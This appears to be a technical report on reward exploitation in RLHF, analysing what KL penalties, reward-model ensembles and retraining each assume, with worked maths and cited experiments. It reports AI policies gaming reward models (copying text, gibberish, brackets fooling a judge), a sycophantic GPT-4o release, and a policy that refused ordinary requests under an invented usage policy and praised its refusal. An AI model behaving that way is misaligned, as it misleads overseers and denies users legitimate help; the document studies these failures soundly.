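# What KL penalties, reward-model ensembles and reward-model retraining each assume about reward exploitation

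## How a policy exploits a learned reward model, and how a remedy implies a diagnosis

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model toward qualities that people can recognize but cannot write down as a formula, such as the accuracy of a summary or the helpfulness of an answer. People compare outputs, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The language model being trained is called the policy, which is mathematically a probability distribution over outputs for each input. RLHF uses a reward model because collecting human judgments is slow and expensive. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), one of the first applications to language, used about 60,000 human comparisons for a summarization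 task and ran two million training episodes.

A reward model is an estimate, and training pushes the policy toward whatever the estimate overrates. Reward exploitation, which much of the literature calls reward hacking, means earning reward for outputs that the intended standard would not reward. For example, in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), policies trained against a small language model acting as judge produced very long replies, repeated earlier turns word for word, and put several alternative answers in parentheses. Filters and a length-based reward stopped some of these behaviors but led to others.

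Reward exploitation also affects released products. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began to withdraw it three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI said this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. In 2026, OpenAI traced its models' frequent mentions of goblins to a reward signal that favored creature metaphors in a "Nerdy" personality setting. That setting produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the training data, according to its *Where the goblins came from*.

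Engineers commonly respond to exploitation in one of three ways. They may subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from a fixed reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. They may score each output with an ensemble of reward models and lower its score where the models disagree. Or they may collect new judgements on the policy's latest outputs and retrain the reward model. Each remedy is enough only if exploitation has a particular cause, and that cause differs for each remedy.

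### From comparisons to a score

Reward models usually learn from comparisons because people are bad at absolute grades. Ziegler and colleagues found early on that their raters could not give consistent fine-grained numbers. The standard bridge from comparisons to scores is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For an input x and two outputs y₁ and y₀, it assumes

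P(a rater prefers y₁ to y₀) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the score. Equal scores give even odds, a lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points gives 88%. To build r, engineers typically take a language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number. Training then minimizes −log σ(r(preferred output) − r(rejected output)), averaged over the dataset. This loss is large when the network scores the rejected output well above the preferred one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used this loss for summaries of Reddit posts.

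Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding ten points to the score of every output for a given input changes nothing. The formula also assumes that one number per output can explain people's choices. *Lecture 8* of an online course on RLHF lists reasons to doubt this: preferences drift during labeling, depend on framing, have several dimensions, and can be circular when the choices get complex.

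### Maximizing the score, and measuring how far the policy has moved

Reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model repeats three steps: the policy generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring outputs more probable. The usual algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update. Best-of-n selection is simpler and doesn't train the policy. It draws n outputs from the reference policy, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods maximize the proxy reward, the score that stands in for the real goal.

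To compare amounts of optimization, researchers measure the distance between the optimized policy π and the reference policy ρ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ ρ) = the average of log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) over outputs y drawn from π.

The divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and is zero if the policies are identical. If π samples from ρ but keeps only outputs from a set that ρ produces 1% of the time, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

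For best-of-n, researchers usually estimate the KL divergence with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n instead of measuring it. The formula gives about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000, so a sixtyfold increase in sampling adds only about four nats. But the formula can overstate the divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. This happens, for instance, when the reference policy has just two equally likely outputs, because even always choosing the better one gives a divergence of only log 2.

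### The gold-model experiment

Researchers knew about exploitation before anyone had measured it well, because measuring it takes many human judgements at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized policies against a proxy, by PPO or by best-of-n, and tracked the proxy and gold scores. Apart from one sweep over penalty strengths, the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

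The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. This pattern is overoptimization, the measurable form of reward exploitation. In *Lecture 9* of the same course, Nathan Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does worse on held-out data under the same measure. An overoptimized policy has improved at the proxy, even on new inputs, but a higher proxy reward no longer means that the policy is closer to the goal.

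Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward under reinforcement learning with

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The coefficient α sets how fast the early gains come, and β sets how fast they erode. With α = 2 and β = 0.6, values picked for easy arithmetic and not fitted to any run, the slope α − β − β log d reaches zero at d = e^(α/β − 1), about 10.3, or 106 nats. Gold reward at that point is β times d, about 6.2. It is back to zero at d = e^(α/β), near 28, where the policy is no better than when it started. The curve is quite flat on the way up, so 25 nats, less than a quarter of the KL at the peak, already yield about 5.2. But the position of the peak is sensitive to β. Raising β to 0.8 moves the peak in to 20 nats and lowers it to 3.6. In the experiment, α hardly changed with the size of the proxy model, while β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew,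 so larger reward models gave a later and higher peak.

Best-of-n followed a different curve, d(α − βd). The researchers chose that form using data up to n = 1,000 before testing it at n = 60,000, so it was a real prediction. They note that the reinforcement-learning form has an infinite slope at d = 0 and so cannot be right near the origin. They also found that PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization, which makes KL divergence a poor measure for comparing methods. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxy learned almost nothing. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same divergence, so policy size mattered less than one might expect.

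The curve is probably not an artifact of using one network to judge another, since Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same pattern with human judges. They trained summarization policies with varying strengths of optimization and asked human labelers to compare the results with reference summaries. Quality improved under light optimization but declined as optimization grew stronger, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

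*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) reports a larger replication, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It also offers a theory of the rising part of the curve. Suppose the gold rewards of possible outputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the reference policy picks among the outputs without regard to reward. A policy within K nats of the reference can then gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. With the best choice of t, this bound becomes σ√(2K), which matches the square-root rise found in the 2022 experiment. The amount of data also limits the gain, because M comparisons cover at most 2M outputs, and the highest of m normal draws exceeds the average by only about σ√(2 log m). The gain therefore grows roughly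 as the square root of K or log M, whichever is smaller. Where data are the limit, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

The measured peaks fit this well (R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy with clean labels), although a plain logarithm fits nearly as well at 0.990. The pattern also held when label noise flipped a third of the comparisons. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted samples from the reference policy and did not train a policy, so their results do not test PPO. Their theory also bounds the rise in gold reward but does not predict the fall. Their proof assumes that the proxy gives each output its exact expected gold reward given the comparisons, and for such a proxy the expected gold reward always equals the expected proxy reward. A real reward model is a neural network that has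 to extrapolate to outputs unlike any in its training data.

The gold-model method can miss exploitation because a policy can fool the gold model too. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate it. Policies trained against judges that scored outputs directly showed the familiar rise and fall in gold score, and larger judges only delayed the fall. With judges that reasoned before scoring, the gold score kept climbing. When the researchers read the outputs of the best-scoring policy, they found it refusing ordinary requests, inventing a usage policy that forbade them, and then praising its own refusal. A rising gold score is therefore weaker evidence of quality than a falling one is of exploitation.

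### Three parts of the gap

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the proxy gap as the true reward of an output minus its proxy reward. To see what each remedy could possibly do about the gap, it helps to turn the sign around and cut it into pieces. For a given output, let S be the reward model's score and V the value that the designers intended the score to track. Let J be the score that the raters' judgements would support if enough raters judged this very output. And let A be the average score from many imaginary reruns of reward-model training, with the same recipe, the same raters and the same source of outputs, but with a fresh sample of comparisons and a new random seed each time. Then, with all four on a common scale,

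S − V = (J − V) + (A − J) + (S − A).

Suppose the reward model gives a summary 3.0 where the intended value is 1.0. If the raters would support 1.5 and reruns of the reward model's training average 2.6, then 0.5 of the excess is the raters' own error, 1.1 is error that any reward model of this kind would make when trained on this kind of data, and 0.4 is specific to this model.

The summarization policies trained by Ziegler and colleagues clearly show the raters' error, J − V. The policies became "smart copiers" that lifted whole sentences from the article, and labelers preferred their summaries to human-written ones. One explanation in the paper is that some labelers checked accuracy by looking for copied text, which is quick but rewards copying. A reward model that predicted those labelers perfectly would also have rewarded copying. Gao and colleagues state that their experiment leaves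 out this error, because the gold model is both rater and standard. *BA-DPO* (2026) proves that a bias common to all annotators can pass into the learned reward, but the deviations of individual annotators cannot, because the reward depends only on the prompt and the response. In this report's terms, those individual deviations act as label noise and mostly end up in S − A rather than J − V.

The shared error, A − J, comes largely from extrapolation. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Stiennon and colleagues measured something similar. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Training with a new random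 seed would probably not fix this, since the error seems to come from the comparisons in the training data.

A rerun would change only the varying error, S − A. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) compares two training methods for reward models over five random seeds each. One method led by 5.16 points on a reasoning benchmark, with an uncertainty of 2.13 points from the seeds alone. Models can differ much more on a single output. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a judge built on Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer to 84.7% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B never accepted it under the same prompt. This example illustrates idiosyncratic error but doesn't measure S − A, because it compares two different models rather than two seeds of one.

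These parts behave differently under optimization. Averaging reduces only the error that cancels out. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) makes this point formally for noise and bias in rewards. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed, each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average, Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)) points of gold reward. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. The fraction is always positive, so this kind of noise can shrink the gain in gold reward but can't make gold reward fall. Since gold reward did fall, either the noise didn't meet these assumptions or there was another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the reward model's failure on outputs outside its training distribution, which is the shared part of the error.

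The split is an explanatory device. Nobody runs the reruns that define A, and no single J exists where raters disagree for good reasons. The split follows the textbook decomposition of prediction error into bias, variance and irreducible noise, which researchers typically estimate by retraining on other seeds or data samples, as *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) notes. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) instead uses squared bias, two variances and a covariance, and takes its variances over a policy's outputs rather than over retrained models. Lambert reports that John Schulman separates three problems: the reward model cannot fit preferences perfectly, it overfits its data, and the policy trains too hard against it. How much error counts as shared also depends on what the reruns hold fixed. If they vary the network's architecture as well as its seed, some of the shared error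 becomes varying error.

### Reading a remedy as a diagnosis

The simplest remedy is to average the scores of many reward models, each trained on its own sample of comparisons. This brings S close to A but leaves the rest of the gap unchanged, so it would be sufficient only if A, J and V nearly agreed on every output the policy comes to produce. Anyone who proposes averaging as a complete remedy is therefore claiming that reward models are right on average and that exploitation comes from individual models' deviations from that average. One can test this claim by training a policy against the average and checking whether gold reward still falls.

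The same move works for any remedy. List the premises under which it would be enough, and then check them one at a time against theory and experiment. For the three common remedies, the diagnoses are these:

- The KL penalty implies that the reward model is valid only locally: its scores track the intended standard on outputs like those of the reference policy and go wrong further away.
- The ensemble with a penalty for disagreement implies that scores are noisy measurements: separately trained reward models go wrong in different ways, so their disagreement reveals where the error is.
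- Retraining implies that the reward model is out of date: it fits the outputs, or the standard, of an earlier moment, and fresh judgements would put it right.

A remedy can help even if it is not sufficient to prevent reward exploitation. More than one diagnosis can also be correct. For example, a reward model can be noisy near the reference policy and systematically wrong far from it.

An engineer can use a remedy without accepting the diagnosis it implies, though some researchers do accept it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the KL penalty as a way to keep the policy close to the reward model's training data. Ziegler and colleagues give that reason too, along with two others. The penalty kept the policy's outputs varied, and in their style tasks it was part of the task itself, because raters judged only style and the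 penalty was there to keep the text coherent and on topic. When a penalty is used to prevent gibberish, its use is little evidence of where the reward model is valid. Liu and colleagues also decided on practical grounds, leaving the penalty out of their main runs because they had not seen it improve results.

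## The KL penalty treats the reward model as valid near the reference policy

With a KL penalty, training no longer maximizes the average score alone. It maximizes

(average of r(x, y) over outputs y drawn from π) − λ KL(π ‖ ρ),

where ρ is the reference policy, as before, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (Many papers write β for λ.) *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation: the reward model scores the finished output once, while each token, or word fragment, incurs its own share of the penalty, λ times the difference between its log-probabilities under the two policies.

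λ is the number of points of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence from the reference policy. Ziegler and colleagues fixed it at 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. In their style tasks they set a target divergence instead, 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment, and an automatic controller raised λ when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when below. They had found that runs with the same λ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences.

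For a given input, exactly one policy maximizes the penalized objective:

π*(y) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof, which also appears in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), needs little more than a substitution. Solving the formula for the score gives r(y) = λ log(π*(y)/ρ(y)) + λ log Z. Put this into the objective and ρ cancels, leaving λ log Z − λ KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second costs nothing only when π equals π*. Real training only approximates this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated it for a small model and found a significant gap after two million training episodes, which longer training largely closed.

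Suppose the reference policy gives a good reply with probability 0.01, and the reward model scores that reply 2. An exploit has a reference probability of 0.000001 and a score of 6. At λ = 1, the good reply has weight 0.01 · e², about 0.074, and the exploit has weight 0.000001 · e⁶, about 0.0004, so the good reply is about 180 times as likely. At λ = 0.25, the exponents become 8 and 24, and the exploit is about 890 times as likely. The two are equally likely at λ ≈ 0.43. In general, an output that is k times rarer than another under the reference policy must score λ log k points higher to become equally likely.

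The formula has no term for the error in the score. At λ = 1 the penalty suppresses the exploit because the exploit is rare, and it would equally suppress a rare reply that deserved a 6. If the reference policy produced the exploit 1% of the time, the exploit would be 55 times as likely as the good reply even at λ = 1. So the penalty works against exploitation only if the reference policy rarely produces the outputs that the reward model overrates.

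### The premises of local validity

Ziegler and colleagues adopted the KL penalty from earlier work on sequence generation by Natasha Jaques and colleagues. They used it partly to keep the policy close to the reward model's training data. In their simplest setup, this meant keeping it close to the reference policy, because the reward model learned only from human choices among that policy's outputs. They warned that a very different policy would subject the reward model to a large distribution shift.

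A year later, Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. But the reference policy matched the training data less closely in their project. Their penalty measured distance from one supervised model, while their labelers had compared summaries from several sources, including the current policy, the initial policy, human writers and baselines.

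Researchers still use this rationale. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) describe the penalty's main purpose as limiting the consequences of reward-model error. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) lists mitigating reward hacking as one reason for the penalty, alongside stable results and fluency.

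As a complete remedy for exploitation, the penalty rests on four premises:

- The reward model is accurate on the reference policy's outputs.
- Its error grows with distance from those outputs.
- KL divergence measures that distance.
- The reference policy's own behavior is acceptable.

Accuracy here means agreement with the intended standard, not only with the raters. Ziegler and colleagues trained their "smart copiers" under a KL penalty throughout, yet the most heavily trained ones copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. One explanation in the paper is that the starting model already copied some of the time, and training reinforced the copying because copied text was accurate. If so, the raters were lenient toward copying that the reference policy already produced, and a penalty on distance from that policy gives little protection against it.

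If the reward model's error did not grow with distance from the reference policy, the penalty would mostly hold the policy back from real improvement. Kwa and colleagues cite the gold-reward curve of Gao and colleagues as evidence that error does grow with distance. The curve is reasonable evidence for the reward models in that experiment, but it plots averages, so it can't show which outputs were scored wrongly.

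A policy can have a small KL divergence from the reference policy and still sometimes produce outputs that the reference policy almost never would, because the divergence is an average over everything the policy produces. For example, suppose a policy imitates the reference policy 99% of the time and otherwise emits one particular exploit, to which the reference policy gives a probability of one in a million. Its KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats. Whether optimization favors such a policy depends on how high the exploit scores. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores under the reference policy are light-tailed, meaning roughly that very high scores become exponentially rare, then a small divergence allows only a small rise in the average score. They also prove that this protection disappears for heavy-tailed scores. If the errors are normally distributed, the square-root bound on gold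 reward from Aouad and colleagues applies to them as well, so the average error can rise by at most one standard deviation at half a nat and four at 8 nats.

In the clearest case where a KL penalty provably gives good results, the policy can move far from the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues assume that the score is true value plus an independent error, that both are light-tailed, and that true value has no upper limit. The optimal policy's true value then grows without limit as the penalty weight λ shrinks toward zero, because this kind of error has no special tendency to grow with distance from the reference policy. They add that real errors probably aren't independent of true value.

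The last premise matters because a policy can stay close to the reference policy and still behave badly. Ziegler and colleagues discovered this when a bug reversed the sign of the reward while the penalty kept favoring natural language. The policy learned to continue every passage, even an innocent one, with fluent, sexually explicit text, which raters had instructions to mark very low. The team's divergence target for the sentiment task, 10 nats, allows this kind of change. A policy within 10 nats of the reference policy can always produce a kind of output that the reference policy produces once in 22,000 attempts. An engineer who relies on the penalty therefore needs either the reference policy's rare behavior to be acceptable too, or the reward model to mark it down reliably.

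### An exact version: correlated proxies

These premises leave open how accurate the reward model must be and how far the policy may go. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) answers both questions for one precise form of local validity. It calls a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward, over the behavior of a chosen base policy, is r, with r above zero. For a language model, one would sample replies from the base policy, record each reply's proxy reward and true reward, and compute the correlation between them. For an agent that acts over many steps, the correlation is computed over the situations it reaches and the actions it takes there.

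The definition lets the proxy be arbitrarily wrong about behavior that the base policy rarely or never shows. One of the paper's examples is average vehicle speed as a proxy for short commutes. The two are correlated when people drive normally, but not when a policy blocks a highway on-ramp so that traffic already on the highway can move faster.

A proxy with low enough error under the base policy must also correlate with the true reward. If its mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, the correlation r is at least 1 − ε. For example, an error of 20% of the variance guarantees a correlation of at least 0.8.

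Their main theorem compares a new policy with the base policy. Measure each gain in average reward in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of π(y)/ρ(y) − 1 over the new policy's outputs, where π is the new policy and ρ is the base policy. Like KL divergence, it is zero when the policies are identical, but it rises much faster when the new policy makes the base policy's rare outputs more likely. If the new policy samples from the base policy but keeps only a fifth of its outputs, χ² is 4 and the KL divergence is 1.6 nats. If it keeps one output in 17, χ² is 16 and the KL divergence is 2.8 nats. The theorem requires the base policy to give nonzero probability to every output the new policy can produce, a mild condition for most language models.

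The proof splits the proxy into a part that moves with the true reward and a leftover part that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy. Each standard deviation of true gain contributes r standard deviations of proxy gain. Any further proxy gain must come from the leftover part, which has variance 1 − r² under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the new policy can raise the average of the leftover part by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). The bound subtracts this maximum from the proxy gain and multiplies the remainder by 1/r to convert it into true reward.

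If r = 0.8, then √(1 − r²) = 0.6. For a proxy gain of 2 standard deviations at χ² = 4, the leftover part can account for at most 0.6 × √4 = 1.2 of the gain, so the true gain is at least (2 − 1.2)/0.8 = 1.0. At χ² = 16 it could account for 0.6 × √16 = 2.4, more than the whole gain, and the bound falls to −0.5. The theorem then can't rule out a fall in true reward of half a standard deviation, though true reward may not have fallen.

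The proxy gain never exceeds the square root of χ², so the maximum at χ² = 4 is 2. With r = 0.8, the guarantee is positive only for a policy that achieves more than 60% of this maximum. With r = 0.5, the threshold rises to 87%. A weakly correlated proxy therefore gives a positive guarantee only for policies whose proxy gain is close to the maximum for their χ².

A proxy that correlates well under the base policy can be badly wrong only on outputs that the base policy rarely produces, and a policy that favors those outputs has a high χ². The room for error therefore grows as the policy moves away from the base policy, and the theorem doesn't need to assume this separately. But the theorem guarantees an improvement only relative to the base policy, so it still matters whether the base policy was acceptable. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking in the same relative way, as optimization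 that leaves true reward below the base policy's level.

The guarantee does not carry over to KL divergence either. The policy described earlier, which emitted an exploit 1% of the time, has a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from the reference policy but a χ² divergence of about 100. Laidlaw and colleagues write that the usual KL objective lacks theoretical guarantees, and they give this as one reason to change the penalty.

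Their bound also implies how strong the penalty should be. Maximizing the bound means subtracting √χ² multiplied by a coefficient, which is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty. At r = 0.95 the coefficient is about half its value at r = 0.8. To set the penalty this way, an engineer must estimate r from the true rewards of at least a sample of outputs.

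The bound can be too cautious. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive bound. Maximizing the bound in such a case prevents reward hacking but may also prevent any improvement. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps the same definition but trains the policy against the worst reward function consistent with the assumed correlation. This gave better worst-case returns than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, which relies on a single proxy.

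### The reference policy as a prior

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives a different account of the penalty, which applies even if the reward model makes no mistakes. Maximizing average reward would still push a language model to put all its probability on the single best output, or on several if they tie. Korbak et al. call this distribution collapse, and in practice it appears as repetition and a loss of fluency and variety. Reward hacking can make collapse worse, but they treat the two as separate problems, because the objective penalizes any probability left on a second-best output even when the reward model is correct.

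They treat the reference policy as a Bayesian prior, a distribution over outputs before any evidence about their quality, and the reward as that evidence. The optimum π* is then the posterior, the prior updated on the evidence. For instance, let r(y) be the logarithm of the probability that text y is inoffensive. With λ = 1, π* is exactly the distribution of the reference policy's texts given that they are inoffensive. Training with the penalty approximates this posterior, a procedure statisticians call variational inference.

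The worked example fits this reading well. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a four-point lead means that raters would choose the exploit over the good reply at odds of 55 to 1. The prior favors the good reply at 10,000 to 1, so combining the two gives the odds of about 180 to 1 in favor of the good reply. λ sets how much the evidence counts, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that a strong penalty makes the update modest. At λ = 0.25, the 55-to-1 odds are raised to the fourth power, as though four independent judges had agreed, and the exploit wins because one reward model's mistake is counted four times.

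*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference policy gives every output some probability, the optimal policy under the KL penalty does too. This rules out complete collapse but permits something very close to it, as the odds of 890 to 1 at λ = 0.25 illustrate. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximizing average reward itself, which a KL term can only counteract, and only with careful tuning. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that the KL term is needed only to keep the policy near the reference.

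The penalty also splits mathematically into two parts:

−KL(π ‖ ρ) = H(π) + (average of log ρ(y) over outputs y drawn from π).

H is the entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability, so the first part rewards variety. The second rewards outputs that are likely under the reference policy. An experiment by Ziegler and colleagues helps separate the two effects. They rewarded positive sentiment, as scored by a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, and trained one policy with no penalty and another with only an entropy bonus. In the published samples, the policy without a penalty answered different prompts with the same string, which included the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The policy with the entropy bonus wrote more varied text, but it was still gibberish. Both policies averaged a score equivalent to a 99.97% probability of positive sentiment.

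Variety alone was therefore not enough to prevent gibberish, and the pull toward text that is likely under the reference policy was also necessary. This is evidence that the penalty is more than an entropy bonus. It doesn't distinguish the Bayesian account from local validity, because a prior over natural text and a rule against straying from text the classifier can judge would both exclude gibberish.

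The Bayesian account can justify a KL penalty without assuming local validity, because an unpenalized policy would collapse even with a perfect reward model. But it can't explain on its own why the penalty should stop exploitation, because Bayes' rule takes the evidence as given. If the reward model overrates an output by e points, the output's weight in the posterior grows by a factor of exp(e/λ), and the prior offsets this only if the output was correspondingly rare. The penalty therefore stops exploitation only if large errors fall on outputs that are improbable under the reference policy, which is the local-validity assumption. Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given and acknowledge that policies can exploit its weaknesses. They also separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it. When the target favors an exploit, approximating it more closely increases exploitation.

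Under local validity, the reference policy only marks a region where scores are trustworthy. The Bayesian account also treats it as a prior that sets how varied and fluent the final policy should be. This second role makes less sense for some tasks, and Korbak and colleagues concede that there is a case for wanting only the single best summary or translation. But they argue that a full distribution still lets people measure the model's uncertainty, and that comparing several samples often gives a better answer than taking the most probable one.

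The two accounts differ on whether a perfect reward model would still need the penalty. In Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, the penalty's coefficient falls to zero as the correlation approaches 1, so an engineer with a perfect proxy could drop the penalty. Korbak and colleagues would keep it, although they admit that their account offers limited guidance on settings such as its strength.

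## Where the KL penalty has failed

A KL penalty can prevent a collapse in quality. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a chat model against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true standard. The starting policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty they tried raised it slightly, to 16.81. The penalty may have guided the policy toward better replies, or it may only have kept the policy from moving far, which ending the run sooner could also do.

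### Penalizing the policy or stopping early

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty in their gold-model experiment, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. When they plotted gold reward against KL divergence, the runs followed the same curve. A stronger penalty made gold reward level off earlier, but at any given divergence gold reward was no higher than without a penalty. They therefore compare the penalty's effect to early stopping.

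The penalty raised proxy reward at a given divergence, which makes sense because the penalized objective favors policies that earn a lot of proxy reward per nat. But gold reward did not measurably increase, so the gap between the two was wider with the penalty than without it. The group therefore left the penalty out of its other runs.

The result is compatible with local validity, since gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved. It counts against the stronger claim that a penalty leads to better outputs at the same distance. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. They also note that PPO limits each update, so the policy moves away from its starting point more slowly even without an explicit penalty. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and they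 don't know why.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test with a language model as the judge. Their Qwen3-14B judge scored replies from 0 to 9 without reasoning first. They trained five Llama-3.1-8B policies against it, with KL penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All five exploited the judge in much the same way.

These penalties were weaker than they might look. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several replies to each prompt and divides their scores by the standard deviation within the group. A weight of 0.1 therefore subtracts roughly 0.1 standard deviations per nat. At that weight, a reply that starts out a million times rarer than another needs to score only about 1.4 standard deviations higher to become equally likely. If the scores bunch together during training, the standard deviation shrinks, and so does the score lead needed to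 overcome the penalty. A much heavier penalty might have worked better, or might have prevented the policy from learning anything.

Other experiments suggest that the KL penalty can do more than stop training early. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and compared the policies' replies with reference replies. The researchers tuned the penalty for each model size and stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training. The models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters won 12.8%, 21.7% and 44.2% of comparisons without a penalty, and 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% with one. Both groups had early stopping, so it can't explain the difference.

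The penalty also helped against a language-model judge in one of their experiments. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy was trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with a judge of the same size that could see the correct answers. The policy's accuracy started at 37.5%, then fell to 1.9% without a penalty and rose to 55.5% with one. Unpenalized policies fooled the judge by producing extra brackets and new HTML tags. The penalty helped a 0.5-billion-parameter policy only slightly, with 24.2% accuracy compared with 20.7% without it. The equivalence with early stopping therefore holds in some setups and not in others, as the warning from Gao and colleagues suggested.

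### Large rewards at a small divergence

Local validity also assumes that KL divergence is the right measure of distance from the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that this assumption can fail badly when extreme scores are common enough. They call a distribution of scores heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. If the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy within the limit has an average score above the target.

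The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold t, and let the policy produce outputs that score above t with probability c/t. These outputs add at least about c to the average score. The divergence is approximately

(c/t) · log((c/t)/P(X > t)),

where P(X > t) is the probability that the reference policy's score exceeds t. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as the threshold rises.

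For example, suppose P(X > t) = 1/t², so the reference policy scores above 1,000 once in a million outputs. A policy that does so 1% of the time gains about 20 points on average, at a divergence of 0.08 nats. A policy that scores above a million once in 100,000 outputs also gains about 20 points, but its divergence is below 0.0002 nats. With an exponential tail, where P(X > t) = e^(−t), each policy would gain about 10 points at a divergence of about 10 nats.

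Kwa and colleagues call this failure catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If true value is light-tailed but the reward model's errors make its scores heavy-tailed, a policy can earn unlimited proxy reward while its true value is no better than the reference policy's. A stricter penalty wouldn't exclude such a policy, because the policy's KL divergence from the reference is already close to zero.

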